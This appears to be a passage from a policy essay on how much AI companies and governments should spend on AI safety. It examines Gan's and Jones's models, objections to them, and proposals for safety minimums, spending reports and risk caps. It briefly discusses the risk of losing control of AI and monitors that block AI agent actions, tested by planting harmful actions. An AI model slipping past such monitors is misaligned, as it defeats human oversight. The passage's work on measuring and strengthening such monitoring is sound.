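#### A share that changes over time

The simple model also leaves out timing, which Gan models in detail over an 18-month period. The period begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The company starts with 50 percent of its compute in research on stronger models, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers. Without changes, the probability of permanently losing control is 75 percent. Gan takes that number from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project and does not treat it as a forecast.

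Gan then asks what the company could achieve if customers gave up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received in those 18 months. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent would take that much value from customers and cut the probability to 57.7 percent. A plan that starts with more than a third of compute in safety and drops to 5 percent by the halfway point would take the same value from customers but cut the probability to 51.0 percent. Starting early works better because the research protects against all the danger still to come, and because customers lose less while models are weaker and there are fewer computers.

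These results depend heavily on assumptions about safety research. In the model, half of all safety progress needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of compute. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up safety progress by only about a fifth, though nobody has measured the actual effect.

The AI Futures Project also opposes constant percentages, but it wants the extra effort to come later. It argues that restricting research compute to a fixed share slows development mostly at low levels of capability, when the danger is smaller and the available AI systems are less useful for safety research. Its analysis is about slowing development and Gan's is about funding safety, but much of their disagreement is over how quickly AI will improve safety research. In Gan's model, delaying safety work relative to serving customers could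 make sense only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the 18 months.

Gan also asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from work on stronger models. If a company could immediately sell all the compute it frees at the end of the period, slowing research would be expensive, so the compute should come from customers. But if research already takes more than about 64 percent of total compute, it should come from research. At Anthropic, at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, including research, internal use and free users. Gan therefore thinks Anthropic should slow its work on stronger models, though research alone could account for less than 64 percent.

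### Starting from the lives at risk

Charles Jones avoids the choice of denominator by asking how much a whole society should spend. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same basic logic as Harvey and Michalowski's rule for Trident, but counts everyone alive among the possible victims.

The model follows a typical person with income y, who spends x on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest, c. After a period of several years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

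u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

where u(c) is the benefit of consumption now, V is the value of the life that remains after the danger has passed, and β discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much in reduced risk as it would have been in consumption. If s is now the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. When they write safety rules, American agencies typically value a life at about $10 million, or around 180 times annual consumption per person. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1 percent, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP.

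The full model uses an exponential curve like the one above, with an added part of the risk that no amount of money can remove:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·exp(−αx)

In the baseline case, the risk without any spending (δ₀) is 1 percent over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it (φ = 0.5). Spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would remove half of that half, which sets α. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The table shows the best annual spending when one assumption changes at a time.

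| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future generations count as much as modest altruism suggests | 29.5% |

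As in the simpler model, the optimal level of spending is lower when money is either much less or much more effective than in the baseline.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. Raising the upper limit on the risk to 10 percent increased the average to 20.7 percent of GDP.

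#### A problem with the baseline

These shares look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline, each person gives up 15.8 percent of income for ten years, or about 1.6 years' income in total, to cut the risk of death from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones values a remaining life at roughly 120 years of consumption, after discounting and allowing for the ten years that have passed. The reduction of a third of a percentage point is therefore worth about 0.4 years' income, about a quarter of what people would pay for it.

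The reason seems to be a mismatch of units. The model values lives in years of consumption, but it appears to include the cost of only one year of a ten-year programme. Including the cost of all ten years reduces optimal spending in the baseline to zero. With the other assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, optimal spending is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

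Jones's broader case can survive this correction only if it assumes a risk higher than the deliberately cautious 1 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

The result of the quick calculation also falls, from 1.8 percent of GDP to 0.18 percent (about $56 billion a year). It stays above zero because the calculation assumes the first few dollars spent are extremely effective.

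Jones has offered several figures for policy. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of one percent of GDP. By Gilson's interview in January 2026, the figure was at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is nearly five times what the United States planned to spend on all its nuclear forces in 2025.

Jones also compares the problem with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. The comparison shows how much people were willing to lose in an emergency, though Jones does not claim that it was the right amount.

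#### Other objections to Jones's method

The weakest number in the model is how much risk each dollar removes. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked what Jones had assumed about this, and doubted that reducing the risk was easy, since many people working on it accuse one another of making it worse. Jones draws the number from a wide range that isn't based on evidence from actual safety work and excludes the possibility that some spending increases the risk.

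*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that this kind of work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering its incentives to harm or help them. If the objection is right, the risk could be much lower than the surveys suggest. The objection doesn't apply to the danger from people who misuse AI, which Jones also has in mind.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, even at the very low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. This is even larger than Jones's 1 percent. But they compare a risky future with one in which the payments guarantee a good outcome. Their figure is therefore the most that complete safety would be worth, and no one can currently provide complete safety.

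Willingness to pay to save a life also differs from the lowest cost of saving one. *The non EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* stresses that its research is for governments deciding whether to give up some GDP, and that charities should not compare its values with the roughly $5,000 it can cost to save a life through a donation. Fetter and von Hippel's comparison of the Trident refit with cancer screening raised the same issue.

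Whatever the right total is, the method only estimates what a country should spend and doesn't set a share for each company. If OpenAI applied the 8.1 percent nuclear share to the $50 billion it has committed to compute in 2026, it would spend about $4 billion on safety. That might be generous for one company but still a small part of what the country ought to spend. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips as one way to raise the rest.

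### A minimum, a reporting format or a safety limit

The nuclear record could still be used more modestly, for example to set a minimum. Any AI company that spends a smaller share on safety than the nuclear weapons programme would have to explain why. This would at least expose a company that spends almost nothing. But a company could meet an 8 percent minimum largely by protecting its trade secrets, so regulators would need separate minimums for security and for other safety work. The minimum for other safety work would be only about 1 percent if based on the warhead budget, and would probably not change what the leading companies do.

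The AI Futures Project has a better way to set a minimum for safety work, one that doesn't rely on nuclear precedent. It suggests starting at about 5 percent of a company's compute, which is low enough that little harm would follow if the company secretly used it all to make models more capable. If the arrangement worked, the government could raise the minimum to around 25 percent. By the rough estimate above, Anthropic's safety work used about 3.6 percent of its compute in July, so even the starting minimum might require Anthropic to increase that share.

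The proposal also addresses the problem of deciding what counts as safety by requiring companies to publish the code and results from the reserved compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for ordinary research would be giving the results to its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their newest models.

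#### A common way to report

The warhead budget may be more useful for AI as a model for reporting spending than as a source for the safety share. The yearly request lists separate amounts and describes what each one pays for, so critics can argue about which of them count as safety.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their research AI systems carry out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these measurements.

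One week of approximate labels falls far short of an audited account. Gan notes that Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as a single pool, which the company assesses as a whole rather than by task. Six AI and chip companies agreed to a White House accord in September 2026 that covers monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, but it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

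A useful report would give a full year's spending in dollars and compute use for each of the four kinds of safety work, alongside the company's totals for research and for all costs. It would put training that makes models both safer and more useful and the filters on their own separate lines. Readers could then calculate a safety share using their own definition, so the company would not have to.

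#### Limits on risk

The nuclear programme set numerical targets for accidents, not for spending. An AI equivalent would cap the probability of a disaster and let each company find the cheapest way to stay below it. A company that made its filters twenty times cheaper would get credit for the saving, whereas a spending rule would penalise it.

The AI Futures Project would prefer, in principle, that independent assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government require the company to keep that risk under a limit. In one example with three leading companies, the limit is roughly 1 percent per company per month. If all three stayed exactly at the limit for a year and their risks were independent, the chance of a disaster would be about 30 percent.

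The project calls this limit enormously high and contrasts it with aviation, where the American regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. At that rate, the risk over a month of nonstop flight would be less than one in a million. The project chose the looser limit because it doubts that the United States could do much better alone while staying ahead of China.

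The main objection is that nobody can measure AI risk well enough to enforce such a limit. Warhead designers could multiply the failure rates of two independent switches, but people assessing AI would have to rely largely on judgement. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A minimum share of compute is cruder but easier to check.

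Regulators could start with narrower limits on things companies can count. In August 2026, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion actions by AI agents, according to IT之家. That is over 20,000 actions, but the figure doesn't include dangerous ones that got through. Testers could plant harmful actions among ordinary ones and count how many the monitor misses. A regulator could then set a maximum miss rate, and the company would have to spend whatever it took to meet it.
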